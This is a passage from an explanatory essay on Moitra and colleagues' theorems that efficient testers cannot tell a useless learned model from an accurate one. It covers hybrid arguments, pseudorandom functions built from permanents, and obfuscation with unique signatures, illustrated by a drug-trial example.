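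Take any test that reads a table and accepts or rejects it in O(nʳ) time. Let p(i) be the probability that it accepts a table whose first i entries come from g, with a random key, and whose other entries are coin flips. Then p(0) is its probability of accepting a table of coin flips, and p(N) is its probability of accepting a table from g. The difference is the sum of N steps:

p(N) − p(0) = [p(1) − p(0)] + [p(2) − p(1)] + … + [p(N) − p(N − 1)].

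Each step changes only one entry from a coin flip to the correct bit. If this makes the test more likely to accept, the test can help predict that entry. The predictor takes entries 1 to i − 1 as input and predicts entry i. Like the learner in Vadhan's proof, it guesses the entry by flipping a coin, fills the later entries with coin flips and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test accepts and predicts the opposite bit otherwise.

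Let u be the probability that the test accepts when the guess is correct, and w the probability that it accepts when the guess is wrong. A correct guess gives a table whose first i entries come from g, so u = p(i). A coin flip is correct half the time, so p(i − 1) = (u + w)/2. The predictor is right if the guess was correct and the test accepted, or if the guess was wrong and the test rejected. The probability of this is

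½u + ½(1 − w) = ½ + (u − w)/2 = ½ + p(i) − p(i − 1).

For example, if the test accepts 52 per cent of the tables with a correct guess and 50 per cent of those with a wrong one, then p(i) is 0.52, p(i − 1) is 0.51, and the predictor is right 51 per cent of the time.

But no predictor this fast is right with probability above ½ + 1/nʳ. Each step therefore raises the acceptance probability by at most 1/nʳ, and all N steps together by at most N/nʳ. Since N is at most nᵃ⁺¹ and r is at least a + 2, the total is at most 1/n. By the same reasoning, applied to the test with its answers swapped, the probability can't fall by more than 1/n either.

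Yao proved the general form of this result in 1982. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* presents it as the theorem that the next-bit test is universal, meaning that if no fast algorithm can predict the next bit of a string, none can distinguish the string from random bits. Its proof also loses a factor equal to the number of bits.

That factor is easy to overlook. In *An Overview of the Hybrid Argument*, Fischlin and Mittelbach (2021) warn that cryptographers often gloss over the details of such proofs. One example is the common claim that if each table in a sequence is indistinguishable from the next, the first is indistinguishable from the last. In the lookup-table proof, the number of steps grows with n, so even if each difference shrinks to zero, differences as large as 1/N could add up to 1. Moitra and colleagues avoid this by choosing r large enough that a single bound of 1/nʳ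 holds for every step and keeps the total small.

### From the table to the whole game

The tester sees labelled examples as well as a table, so Moitra and colleagues must also show that the two together do not reveal the coin. They compare both cases with a fictitious third case, in which the table consists of coin flips and the examples are random inputs with labels taken from that same table.

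On heads, the learner's table comes from a key that fits the examples but may not be the secret one. The tester's view is still the same as if someone had drawn the learner's key at random, written out its table and read the labels from it. Once the inputs are fixed, the keys fall into groups that give the same labels, and the learner picks at random from the group that contains the secret key. If there are four equally likely secret keys, and 00 and 01 form a group, the learner picks 00 half the time when the secret key is either of those two. Its overall probability of picking 00 is therefore 1/4, as for every other key.

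Anyone who has a table can therefore reproduce what the tester sees by drawing random inputs and looking up their labels. A table from g gives the view on heads, and a table of coin flips gives the fictitious view. A tester that distinguished the two views would also distinguish the tables, so its acceptance probabilities on the two views differ by at most 1/n.

For tails, we again start with a table that comes either from g or from coin flips. We draw random inputs, keep the table's entries at those inputs, and replace all the others with new coin flips. The result is the view on tails if the table came from g, and the fictitious view if it came from coin flips, since every entry is then still a coin flip. The acceptance probabilities again differ by at most 1/n.

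So the tester's acceptance probabilities on heads and tails differ by at most 2/n, and it names the coin correctly with probability at most ½ + 1/n. For all sufficiently large n, every fast tester therefore does hardly better than guessing, which is a stronger result than weak spoofing requires. The weaker definition is needed for the case in which permanents are hard to compute, because the proof there shows only that the function is hard at infinitely many lengths.

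### A thousand markers and a thousand patients

Suppose the drug company records 1,000 markers for each of 1,000 patients and wants to deceive testers that run in n² time. Then n = 1,000, a = 1, c = 2 and r = 4. The table has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries, since 2²⁰ would exceed n² = 1,000,000. The first 19 markers select the entry, and the other 981 are irrelevant.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 524,288 |
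| Entries that occur in the examples | at most 1,000, or 0.2% |
| Average accuracy of the model on tails | 50.1% |
| Length of the key | about 120 bits |
| Number of keys | n¹² = 10³⁶ |
| Limit on the change in acceptance probability from one entry | 1/n⁴ = 10⁻¹² |
| Limit for all entries together | about 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The model on tails is right on the 0.2 per cent of entries that it copied and on about half of the others. Its accuracy varies with the coin flips but is nearly always between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent.

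The model on heads is much better, even if the learner picks a wrong key. A table that is wrong on more than 10 per cent of its entries fits 1,000 random examples with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. There are 10³⁶ keys, so the probability that any table this bad fits the data is less than one in a billion.

If the limits in the last two rows applied at this length, the tester would name the coin with probability at most 0.5000005. The proof guarantees those limits only for sufficiently long inputs, and a thousand bits is far too short.

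A tester limited to n² steps, here a million, has time to do little more than read the table and the training examples, which contain a million bits of markers. It could still count the ones in the table, or check whether neighbouring entries agree unusually often. The hybrid argument covers these and all other tests within the time limit.

The description-length test fails too. Both tables are 524,288 bits long, far too long for 1,000 examples to bound their error usefully. The table on heads also has a short description, its 120-bit key, which would limit its true error to 8.8 per cent with a failure probability of 1 per cent. But a tester given the key would have to compute g to check the key against the examples, and that takes longer than the tester has. The proof still works if the learner publishes a key that fits the examples, because the predictor in the hybrid argument may use that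 key. An honest developer who found the true rule therefore cannot convince a fast tester by revealing it.

### The tester lacks labels, not inputs

Every string of 1,000 bits describes a possible patient, so the tester can invent as many new patients as it likes. It can find out what the model would recommend without them, because the table lists every answer the model can give. The only thing it doesn't know is which drug is correct for each new patient.

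One fresh labelled example would still let the tester win about 75 per cent of the time, because the example would almost certainly fall on an entry the learner never saw.

The tester could also try to work out the correct labels from the examples it already has. These examples contain enough information, because hardly any wrong key fits 1,000 patients. With enough time, the tester could run the learner's search and check whether any key it finds produces the model's table. The tester therefore needs more labels only because its time is limited, whereas with the table of coin flips, no amount of computing would reveal the missing labels.

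The tester also lacks the time to find an accurate surrogate to compare the model with. The public procedure in the theorem ensures this by choosing a target of the right difficulty. A drug company can't choose the difficulty of its target, because the correct treatment depends on the disease.

### What the search costs

The learner has to search n¹² keys to hide the table from testers that run in n² time. It counts as efficient because n¹² is polynomial in n, but when n = 1,000 that is 10³⁶ keys. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ years. A tester that ran a billion steps a second would use up its million steps in a millisecond.

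The learner must search more keys to deceive a more realistic tester. Each additional power of n in the tester's time limit multiplies the number of keys by n³, which is a billion in this example. An evaluator who computes for a day at a billion steps a second takes nearly 10¹⁴ steps, or about n⁴·⁶⁵. To deceive this evaluator, the learner would have to search about 10⁶⁰ keys.

The public procedure would not finish either. Computing g for one key requires its values for all smaller keys, which for a random key means about half of all keys. With 10³⁶ keys, nobody could determine the correct drug for even the first patient.

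The guarantee also takes effect only at impractically large input lengths. For inputs of n bits, Moitra and colleagues build g to defeat programs of at most ln(ln n) bits. When n is 1,000, that is less than two bits, too short for any useful program. The guarantee eventually covers every fixed tester, but for a tester with a 100-bit program, n must be at least e^(e¹⁰⁰), a number with about 10⁴³ digits.

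The theorem therefore rules out a general method of testing, but it does not describe a fraud that a company could commit. Nobody can design a test that runs in time n², or any other fixed power of n, and prove that it recognises good models for all efficiently computable targets and all efficient learners. A test may still work for the inputs and targets that occur in practice, but its designer has to state which of their properties it relies on.

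Much of the computation the theorem requires comes from avoiding unproven assumptions. Suppose the public procedure instead filled the table using a good cipher with a 50-bit key. A learner that tried a billion keys a second would need 13 days to search all of the roughly 10¹⁵ keys. An evaluator with the same machine and one hour could try only 0.3 per cent of them. This game could be played in practice, and most evaluators would lose it if trying the keys is the fastest way to break the cipher, which nobody can prove for any practical cipher. An honest developer would also be better off than in the theorem, because an evaluator given the key could check the whole table in well under a second.

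## Building a function that fast tests cannot tell from random

The lookup-table proof needs a function g that a slower program can compute but whose next value no fast program can predict noticeably better than by flipping a coin. Moitra and colleagues construct such a function without assuming anything unproved. They give one construction for the case where a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can compute the *permanent* of a matrix, and another for the case where none can. Most complexity theorists think that none can, but nobody has proved it.

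### The permanent

For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (w, x) and (y, z), the determinant is wz − xy and the permanent is wz + xy. With rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10.

The permanent of an m × m matrix M adds one product for every way of choosing m entries with exactly one in each row and each column:

Perm(M) = Σ M(1, σ(1)) · M(2, σ(2)) · … · M(m, σ(m)),

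where σ runs over all orderings of the numbers 1 to m. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant has just as many, but its minus signs allow a shortcut. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can fill the matrix with zeros until the answer is obvious. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second turns the second row into (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2.

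Permanents can count the ways to assign nurses to shifts. If a matrix has a row for each nurse and a column for each shift, with an entry of 1 when that nurse can work that shift and 0 otherwise, its permanent is the number of ways to give every nurse a different shift that they can work. Valiant proved in 1979 that permanents can also express much more general counting problems. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *A Linear-Optical Proof that the Permanent is #P-Hard*, Valiant's algorithm efficiently turns any logical formula into a matrix whose permanent encodes the number of ways to make the formula true.

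This matters because testers may use random bits. A program that runs for T steps uses at most T of them, so the probability that it accepts a given input is the number of T-bit strings on which it accepts, divided by 2ᵀ. A standard translation expresses the condition that the program accepts with a given string as a logical formula. If permanents were easy to compute, anyone could therefore find the exact acceptance probability without trying all 2ᵀ strings.

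### If permanents are easy

Diagonalisation is a classic way to build a function that no program on a list computes. The function is made to differ from the first program on the first input, from the second program on the second input, and so on. This only ensures that every program is wrong at least once, but the lookup-table proof requires a function that every fast program gets wrong almost half the time.

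Moitra and colleagues list all programs of at most ln(ln n) bits and stop each one after nʳ⁺¹ steps. As before, r is 2 plus the larger of a and c, where nᵃ is the number of training examples and nᶜ is the tester's time limit. They then fill in a table of the values g(k, i), with one row for each key k and one column for each entry number i. To set g(k, i), they give each program on the list the key k and the earlier values in the same row, and calculate the probability that it outputs 1.

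For each program, the construction keeps a running total for the column. Each key adds the program's probability of being right, minus 1/2, so a total near zero means the program has done no better than guessing. The new value is whichever of 0 or 1 makes the sum of the squared totals smaller, or 0 if there is a tie.

Here is one column with four keys and two programs, A and B.

| Key | A outputs 1 | B outputs 1 | Sum of squares with 0 | Sum of squares with 1 | Value chosen | New totals for A and B |
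|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 90% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.4 and −0.1 |
| 01 | 90% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 and −0.4 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.2 and −0.1 |
| 11 | 70% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 and 0.3 |

For key 01, program A is again 90 per cent likely to output 1. A value of 0 would make A wrong a second time and take its total to −0.8, so the rule sets the value to 1. Averaged over the four keys, A is right 50 per cent of the time and B 57.5 per cent.

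With more keys, every program's accuracy must approach 50 per cent. Let T be a program's total before a new key, and let d be the probability that it outputs 1, minus 1/2. The new total is T + d if the value is 1 and T − d if it is 0, and its square is

T² ± 2Td + d².

Adding this up over all programs, the middle terms have opposite signs for the two choices, so at least one choice makes their sum zero or negative. Since d² is at most 1/4, each key adds at most L/4 to the sum of squares, where L is the number of programs. After K keys the sum is at most KL/4, so no program's total exceeds √(KL)/2. Dividing by K gives

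accuracy ≤ ½ + ½√(L/K).

Values chosen by coin flips would typically give totals of about this size too, but the rule is deterministic and guarantees such totals for every program on the list at once.

There are K = n³ʳ keys, so the advantage over guessing is at most ½√L/n¹·⁵ʳ. This is at most 1/nʳ when L ≤ 4nʳ, and L is far smaller than that. Any fixed program that runs in O(nʳ) time is on the list once n is large enough. From then on, it predicts every column with accuracy at most ½ + 1/nʳ, as the lookup-table proof requires.

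The list could be much longer and include every program of at most r · log₂ n bits. There are fewer than 2nʳ such programs, so the bound would still hold, and filling in the table would still take polynomial time. With r = 4, a predictor with a 100-bit program would be on the list once n reached about 34 million, instead of e^(e¹⁰⁰). For a program of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, n would still have to be about 2²⁰⁰⁰.

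The construction needs exact probabilities because the public procedure and the learner must compute the same table. Running a program many times would only estimate them. If the two choices for some value were nearly tied, slightly different estimates could lead to different choices, which would affect later ones. With an efficient algorithm for permanents, both compute the same probabilities and therefore the same table, except with a tiny probability of error.

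### If permanents are hard

If permanents are hard to compute, every efficient algorithm fails on some matrices. This leaves open which sizes are hard and whether typical matrices are hard. Moitra and colleagues need a size m that is slightly too hard for the tester but still feasible for the learner. They find it by starting with 1 × 1 matrices and working upwards.

The construction uses only the remainders of permanents divided by a prime p, which keeps the numbers small. Remainders for enough different primes determine the permanent itself. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 5. So if permanents are hard to compute, their remainders must also be hard to compute for some primes.

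To get from one size to the next, they expand along the first row:

Perm(M) = M(1, 1) · Perm(M₁) + M(1, 2) · Perm(M₂) + … + M(1, m) · Perm(Mₘ),

where Mⱼ is M without its first row and its jth column. Anyone with a program for size m − 1 can therefore handle size m by running it m times. Doing this at every size would take about m! steps in total, so the search looks for a direct program at each size.

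1. For size 1, use the program that returns the matrix's only entry.
2. Increase the size to m. Draw random m × m matrices and compute their permanents by row expansion, using the program for size m − 1.
3. Try every program of at most ln(ln n) bits, with a limit on its running time. Give each one the solved matrices as help.
4. If a program passes a test of whether it computes permanents, correct its remaining errors, adopt it for size m and return to step 2.
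5. If no program passes, even after many attempts with new matrices, stop. The size is m, and row expansion from size m − 1 still computes its permanents.

The programs get solved matrices in step 3 because the tester might be able to work out some permanents from its labelled examples. The search also stops, without having found a hard size, if m exceeds the fifth root of n.

### Checking and correcting a program for permanents

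Both the test in step 4 and the correction rely on the fact that the permanent is a polynomial. Each of its products has m factors, so if M and M′ are two m × m matrices, Perm(M + iM′) is a polynomial in i of degree at most m. Every such polynomial P satisfies

P(0) − (m + 1) · P(1) + … ± P(m + 1) = 0,

where the signs alternate and the coefficients come from row m + 1 of Pascal's triangle. For 2 × 2 matrices they are 1, 3, 3 and 1. Suppose M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and M′ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). The permanents of M, M + M′, M + 2M′ and M + 3M′ are 10, 21, 36 and 55, and

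10 − 3 · 21 + 3 · 36 − 55 = 0.

Someone who knows the last three permanents can therefore calculate the first as 3 · 21 − 3 · 36 + 55 = 10.

The learner corrects a program that is right on most matrices as follows. To find the permanent of any matrix M, it picks a random matrix M′ and runs the program on M + M′, M + 2M′, ..., M + (m + 1)M′. In arithmetic modulo p, each of these is a uniformly random matrix if p is larger than m + 1, even if the program fails on M. If the program is wrong on at most 1/(24m²) of all matrices, then for m = 10 the probability of any error among the 11 answers is at most 0.46 per cent. The learner repeats this with n different choices of M′ and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be right.

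This property, usually called *random self-reducibility*, means that if some permanents of a given size are hard to compute, a noticeable fraction of them must be. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) notes that the same method works for low-degree polynomials in general and that it also corrects quantum algorithms. For the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, nobody knows whether being hard in the worst case implies being hard on average. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family that contains NP, and proves that it is equivalent to a question about estimating the length of the shortest fast program that outputs a given string.

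Testing a program is harder than correcting it, because there is no list of right answers. The test in step 4 checks whether the program's answers satisfy the row expansion on 6mn random matrices and the polynomial identity on 48m²n random pairs. A program that always outputs 0 satisfies both equations, so the test also checks every smaller size, down to 1×1 matrices, whose permanent is their single entry. It can use the same program for these sizes because adding a row and a column that contain a 1 where they meet and zeros elsewhere doesn't change a matrix's permanent. A program that is wrong on at least a fraction 1/(24m²) of random matrices passes with probability at most e⁻ⁿ.

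### Making the labels unpredictable

When the search stops at a hard size, no fast program is right on more than a fraction 1 − 1/(200m) of random matrices. For m = 10, a fast program could still be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and it would then predict the labels far too well.

Moitra and colleagues make the labels less predictable by combining about n^(1/4) matrices into each one. They take one randomly chosen binary digit of each matrix's permanent and compute the *XOR* of these digits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. One wrong digit is enough to reverse the result. If a program got each of k digits right independently with probability 1 − δ, it would get the XOR right with probability

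½ + ½(1 − 2δ)ᵏ.

With δ = 1 per cent and k = 500, this is about 50.002 per cent.

A program might predict the XOR without working out the digits separately. The proof rules this out with a theorem from *Uniform Direct-Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2008). Given a program that predicts the XOR of k values with probability ½ + ε, an efficient algorithm produces a list of about 1/ε² programs. At least one of them computes a single value correctly on all but roughly a log(1/ε)/k fraction of the inputs.

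Their method is easiest to follow for a program that guesses all k values at once and only occasionally gets them all right. They pick a random set of k inputs, run the program on it, and provisionally treat its answers on half of the set as correct. To find the value at a new input x, they draw further sets that contain both x and that half, until the program gives the same answers on the half as before. They then use its answer for x. If the answers on the half were right, this agreement is evidence that the other answers are right too. A further decoding step extends the method from k values to their XOR.

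The algorithm has to return a list of candidates because a poor predictor might partly agree with several functions. Earlier versions of the theorem chose between them using correct answers supplied in advance, which are not available here. Moitra and colleagues instead test the candidates on random matrices whose permanents are already known. If a fast program could predict the XOR labels with probability above ½ + 1/nʳ, one of the candidates would compute permanents of size m too accurately, and the search would have found a short program for that size. Programs in the search can run for a higher power of n steps than the tester, which leaves time for this conversion.

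### Inputs that carry the matrices

The labels now depend on thousands of random matrices, and the learner needs all of them to compute the labels. The public procedure therefore writes the matrices into the inputs. The lookup table has N entries, where N is roughly nᵃ⁺¹ᐟ⁴, and the procedure draws a separate collection of matrices and digit positions for each one. Every input contains:

- the size m and the prime p,
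- the number of a table entry, which determines the label,
- as many blocks as fit, each with the number of a randomly chosen entry and the matrices and digit positions that belong to it.

Most blocks in an input are therefore unrelated to its label. But for large n, the training examples together almost certainly contain a block for every entry of the table. The learner collects these blocks, repeats the search to get a program for permanents of size m, and computes every label. It does this without a secret key, and its only advantage over the tester, who sees the same matrices, is more time.

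As before, the learner then outputs either the correct table or one with coin flips outside the training examples. By the one-entry-at-a-time argument, a tester that was right two-thirds of the time would yield a fast predictor that is right with probability about ½ + 1/(3N). This exceeds ½ + 1/nʳ, which is impossible if the search found a hard size.

The coin-flip model approaches 50 per cent accuracy slowly in this version, because the table is not much longer than the list of examples. With 10,000 examples of 10,000 bits each, the table has 65,536 entries. The examples cover about 14 per cent of them, so the model is right about 57 per cent of the time.

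### Testers that prepare for one input length

Both constructions defeat *uniform* testers, which use one fixed program for inputs of every length. A *non-uniform* tester may also have advice, extra information that can depend on the input length but not on the particular input.

If permanents are easy to compute, a tester with precomputed advice can defeat the construction. The function g is fixed and public, so someone with enough time could compute the values for every key at one input length and store them in a searchable form. A tester could then look up whether the model's table belongs to any key. With 1,000-bit inputs and r = 4, checking the first 160 entries would be enough, because a table of coin flips has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any of the 10³⁶ keys on those entries. No real computer could store so many rows, but the example shows that the theorem does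 not cover testers with unlimited preparation.

If permanents are hard, nobody can prepare the table in advance, because the public procedure draws new matrices for each game. But the search tries only very short programs, so a longer program might compute permanents quickly at the size where the search stopped. A tester with that program could work out all the labels.

### Why the proof covers only infinitely many lengths

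The construction for easy permanents works at every sufficiently large input length, but for hard permanents the proof shows only that the construction works at infinitely many lengths. If the search reached its upper limit at all large n and for every prime up to n, it would provide efficient programs for all the remainders. Combining these programs would make permanents easy, contradicting the assumption that they are hard, so the search must find a hard size for infinitely many n. At other lengths, short programs may handle every size the search tries, and the tester may then be able to compute the labels.

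An earlier result, from *Randomness vs time* (Impagliazzo and Wigderson, 2001), also holds only for infinitely many input sizes. It shows how to replace random bits with computed ones under an assumption about uniform algorithms. Trevisan and Vadhan, in *Pseudorandomness and Average-Case Complexity via Uniform Reductions*, say that its proof also used the permanent, because one can correct programs for the permanent and reduce each input size to the one below. They argue that a method that treats the hard function as a black box cannot give results of this kind for uniform algorithms, so a proof has to use some special property of the function or of the algorithm that attacks it.

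### Assuming a pseudorandom generator instead

Assuming a good pseudorandom generator would make much of this work unnecessary. *Pseudorandom Generators*, a primer on the subject, defines a generator partly by how far it stretches its seed and which algorithms it must fool. Trevisan and Vadhan distinguish two kinds. A cryptographic generator must fool algorithms that run for longer than it does, so its seed has to remain secret. The other kind may run for longer than the algorithms it fools, and can fool them even when they are given the seed. The function g for easy permanents resembles this second kind, since computing it takes more time than the tester has.

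The game with the 50-bit cipher key shows how weak spoofing would work with a cryptographic generator. More generally, if breaking a b-bit key takes at least 2ᵇᐟ² steps, the key needs 8 · log₂ n bits to defeat testers limited to n⁴ steps. That is about 80 bits when n = 1,000, so the learner would have to search about 10²⁴ keys, compared with 10³⁶ in the construction for easy permanents.

| | Moitra and colleagues' construction | Assumed generator with a short key |
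|---|---|---|
| Unproved assumption | None | No attack is much faster than searching the keys |
| Input lengths | All large ones if permanents are easy, infinitely many if they are hard | All lengths for which the assumption holds |
| Testers with advice | Not covered | Covered if the assumption includes them |
| Computing a label | Takes longer than the tester has | Fast for anyone with the key |

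The assumption could be false, and it would certainly be false if permanents were easy to compute. Anyone could then count the keys that fit a generator's output and start with 0, count those that start with 1, and recover the whole key by repeating this for each bit. Cryptographic generators would be impossible, but Moitra and colleagues' first construction would still work, because it only has to fool testers that are too slow to compute g.

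## Hiding wrong answers in scrambled code

The lookup table deceives only testers that have less computing time than the learner. Moitra and colleagues also construct a single learner whose model deceives every efficient tester, including those that run for much longer than the learner did. This is strong spoofing, and they prove it is possible if two cryptographic tools exist: *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs, and a *unique signature scheme*, which lets people mark messages in a way that nobody else can forge. The learner can do this with any polynomial number of training examples.

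### Scrambling a program

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is hard to understand. Ideally, the code would reveal nothing that one could not find out by running the program. Barak and others proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and proposed indistinguishability obfuscation as a weaker goal. An obfuscator of this kind is an efficient algorithm with three properties:

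- The rewritten program gives the same output as the original on every input.
- Its running time is at most polynomial in the original's.
- If two programs have the same length, and give the same output in the same number of steps on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

In the trial with ten genetic markers, for example, one program might recommend drug A to everyone who carries the third marker, while another looks up each patient in a table of all 1,024 correct answers. Suppose a programmer adds useless instructions until the two programs match in length and running time. After obfuscation, no efficient tester can tell whether the code contains the rule or the table.

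The definition applies only to programs that agree on every input, because a tester who knows an input where two programs differ can run the program on it and see which one it is. The perfect model and the coin-flip model differ on half of all valid inputs. Moitra and colleagues therefore have to stop the tester from finding any of those inputs, and also prove that the obfuscated code does not reveal the difference. They use signatures for both.

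### Unique signatures

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check with the matching public key. In a unique signature scheme, exactly one string passes the check for each message.

A toy version uses remainders after division by 33. The public rule is that s is the signature of x if s³ leaves the remainder x. The secret way to find s is to take the remainder of x⁷, which always gives the signature. For x = 2, the signature is 29, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves the remainder 29. Anyone can confirm that 29³ = 24,389 leaves the remainder 2, and no other number from 0 to 32 passes this check.

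Numbers hundreds of digits long would protect the secret exponent, but an attacker could still combine old signatures into new ones. For example, the signature of 3 is 9, and 29 · 9 = 261 leaves the remainder 30, which is the signature of 6. The proof needs a scheme in which no efficient attacker can forge a signature for a new message, even after obtaining signatures for other messages of its choice. Lysyanskaya showed in 2002 that such a scheme exists if a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. In the basic form of that problem, an attacker has to compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ without knowing a or b.

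### What a valid input contains

The public procedure generates a secret key, the matching public key and a large number of random *hash functions*, which shorten strings. Each bit of a hash is 1 if a random selection of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A matrix of zeros and ones lists the selections. For example, if the first bit of the hash covers positions 1 and 2 and the second covers positions 2, 3 and 4, the string 1011 has the hash 10. If the matrix is random, two different strings have the same m-bit hash with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

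A valid input consists of a random string and everything needed to check it. The table gives the sizes for 128-bit strings.

| Part of the input | Size | Same in every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 128 bits | No |
| Public key | Depends on the signature scheme | Yes |
| Hash matrices, 128 for each hash length from 1 to 128 bits | 16,384 matrices, about 135 million bits | Yes |
| Signatures of the string's hashes | 16,384 signatures | No |

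Each signature also covers the length of the hash and the number of its matrix, so nobody can reuse it for a different hash.

Anyone can check an input by recomputing the hashes and verifying the signatures with the public key. Making a new valid input is much harder, because a new string has many hashes that do not occur in the training examples, and only the holder of the secret key can sign them. Changing a signature in an old input does not work either, because only one signature per hash is valid.

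The target labels every valid input 1.

### The two models

The learner writes a program that rejects invalid inputs, using the public key and the matrices it copies from a training example. It doesn't have or need the secret key. What the program does with valid inputs depends on the learner's coin flip.

- On heads, it answers 1 to all of them.
- On tails, it answers 1 to the training examples and to just enough other strings to make up half of the total, starting with the smallest when read as binary numbers. It answers 0 to the rest.

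Three-bit strings give eight possible inputs, numbered 0 to 7. If the training examples are 2 and 6, then on tails the model outputs 1 for inputs 0, 1, 2 and 6, and 0 for inputs 3, 4, 5 and 7. Its true error is 1/2.

Anyone who read the second program would see the trick. The learner therefore pads both programs to the same length and running time, obfuscates the one the coin selected, and hands over only the obfuscated program.

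### Why no efficient tester notices

The proof changes both models in small steps. Each step makes a model reject a few more valid inputs, until it answers 1 to the training examples and rejects everything else. The two models then behave identically, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The proof must also show that no efficient tester can notice any single step.

Each step uses one of the matrices and a hash value that no training example has under that matrix. The changed program rejects every input with this hash value. All valid inputs with this value contain the same signature, which the tester has never seen.

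Suppose a tester did notice the change, and accepted the program more often before the step than after it. Anyone could then use the tester to forge the missing signature:

1. Write a program that behaves like the one before the step unless the input has the chosen hash value. In that case, the program looks at the first bit of the signature inside the input. If the bit is 1, it answers as before. If the bit is 0, it rejects the input.
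2. Obfuscate this program many times, and run the tester on each version.
3. If the tester accepts about as often as it did before the step, the first bit of the signature is 1. If it accepts about as often as it did after the step, the bit is 0.
4. Do the same for every other bit of the signature.

This works because every valid input with the chosen hash value contains the same signature. The new program therefore behaves exactly like either the program before the step or the one after it. If the signature is 101, the programs for its first and third bits behave like the one before the step, and the program for its second bit behaves like the one after. Indistinguishability obfuscation ensures that the tester treats each of them like the program it matches. If a hash value had several valid signatures, some starting with 0 and others with 1, the new program might match neither, and the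 argument would fail.

The forger can write these programs without knowing the signature, because the programs read it from their inputs. It needs training examples to show the tester, and the security definition allows it to request signatures for those. It never requests the missing signature, because no training example has that hash value. A tester that detected the step would therefore break the signature scheme.

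### The proof with 1,000 training examples

The proof works through the possible hash values one at a time, so the hashes must be short enough that this takes a polynomial number of steps. But short hashes often collide, so many new strings share a hash with some training example and get past the check.

Moitra and colleagues choose a hash length of log₂ of the number of training examples, rounded up, plus 2. For 1,000 examples this is 10 + 2 = 12 bits, giving 4,096 possible hashes. Under any one matrix, the examples have at most 1,000 different hashes, so a new string has one of these hashes with probability at most 1,000/4,096, or 24.4 per cent. The proof uses the slightly higher bound of 1/4.

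A single matrix could therefore let through nearly a quarter of all new strings. But with 128-bit strings there are 128 matrices for 12-bit hashes, and by the end the program rejects any input whose hash is unfamiliar under even one of them. A given new string passes all 128 checks with probability at most (1/4)¹²⁸ = 2⁻²⁵⁶. Since there are 2¹²⁸ strings, the probability that at least one new string passes is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

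Going through 4,096 hash values for each of 128 matrices takes 524,288 steps per model. Steps for the hash values of training examples leave the program unchanged, but at least 396,288 other steps can change it.

A tester that names the coin correctly more than 2/3 of the time must accept the perfect model over 33 percentage points more often than the coin-flip model. By the last step, this difference has almost vanished. The two models together go through about a million steps, so at least one step must change the tester's acceptance probability by about one part in 3 million or more. To measure a change that small, the forger has to run the tester about 10¹³ times. It doesn't know which step makes the change, so it has to measure all of them, which takes about 10¹⁹ runs.

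This still counts as efficient, because the number of runs grows only polynomially with the length of the inputs and the number of examples. But needing so many runs weakens the guarantee for inputs of a fixed size. If breaking a signature scheme took 10¹⁹ runs of a tester, the scheme's security would not rule out that tester.

A larger training set does not help the tester. With a million examples, the hashes have 22 bits and the proof takes about 537 million steps per model, but each step is as hard to notice as before.

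### Missing inputs instead of missing labels

In the lookup-table theorem, when permanents are easy, the tester lacks labels but not inputs. Here every correct label is 1, so the tester doesn't need to be given labels, but its only valid inputs are the training examples, on which both models are right. A new valid input without a label would therefore help it as much as a new labelled example.

Strong spoofing works only when the tester is short of new inputs. When the coin lands heads, the learner efficiently finds a perfect model from the training examples. An efficient tester can run the same computation to get its own perfect model. With even a few new inputs, it could then expose a coin-flip model by comparing that model's answers with the perfect model's.

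The drug company's evaluator is in a better position than this tester, because genetic profiles of people who never took either drug may be easy to get. To deceive such an evaluator, the company would need more than obfuscation, such as more computing time than the evaluator has, as in the lookup-table theorem, or published data that doesn't contain enough information to determine the right drug.

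The evaluator could throw the model away and answer 1 to everything, and Moitra and colleagues agree that the target is trivial to learn. Their theorem concerns a different task, certifying a program that someone else supplies. In any strong spoofing game, the evaluator could likewise run the honest learner and use its model instead. The theorem therefore matters most to evaluators who cannot replace the program, such as a regulator who has to approve or reject a company's product.

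Such a regulator might refuse all obfuscated programs. This would exclude both the coin-flip model and the perfect one, so the test would be sound but not complete. An honest developer could get around the refusal by publishing the original program and the random bits that the obfuscator used. The regulator could then repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it produces the same code, and read the original. This works here because the honest program is simple enough for anyone to understand, but a neural network with a billion weights would still be unreadable.

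### Malicious developers and artificial inputs

No real data set contains 16,384 signatures per example, and few developers deliberately build useless models. Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer is an extreme assumption, but argue that it helps show how hard it is to trust a large model trained on private data when new data for checking it are difficult to obtain. They compare a valid input to a natural image, which is easy to recognise but which they treat as hard to generate.

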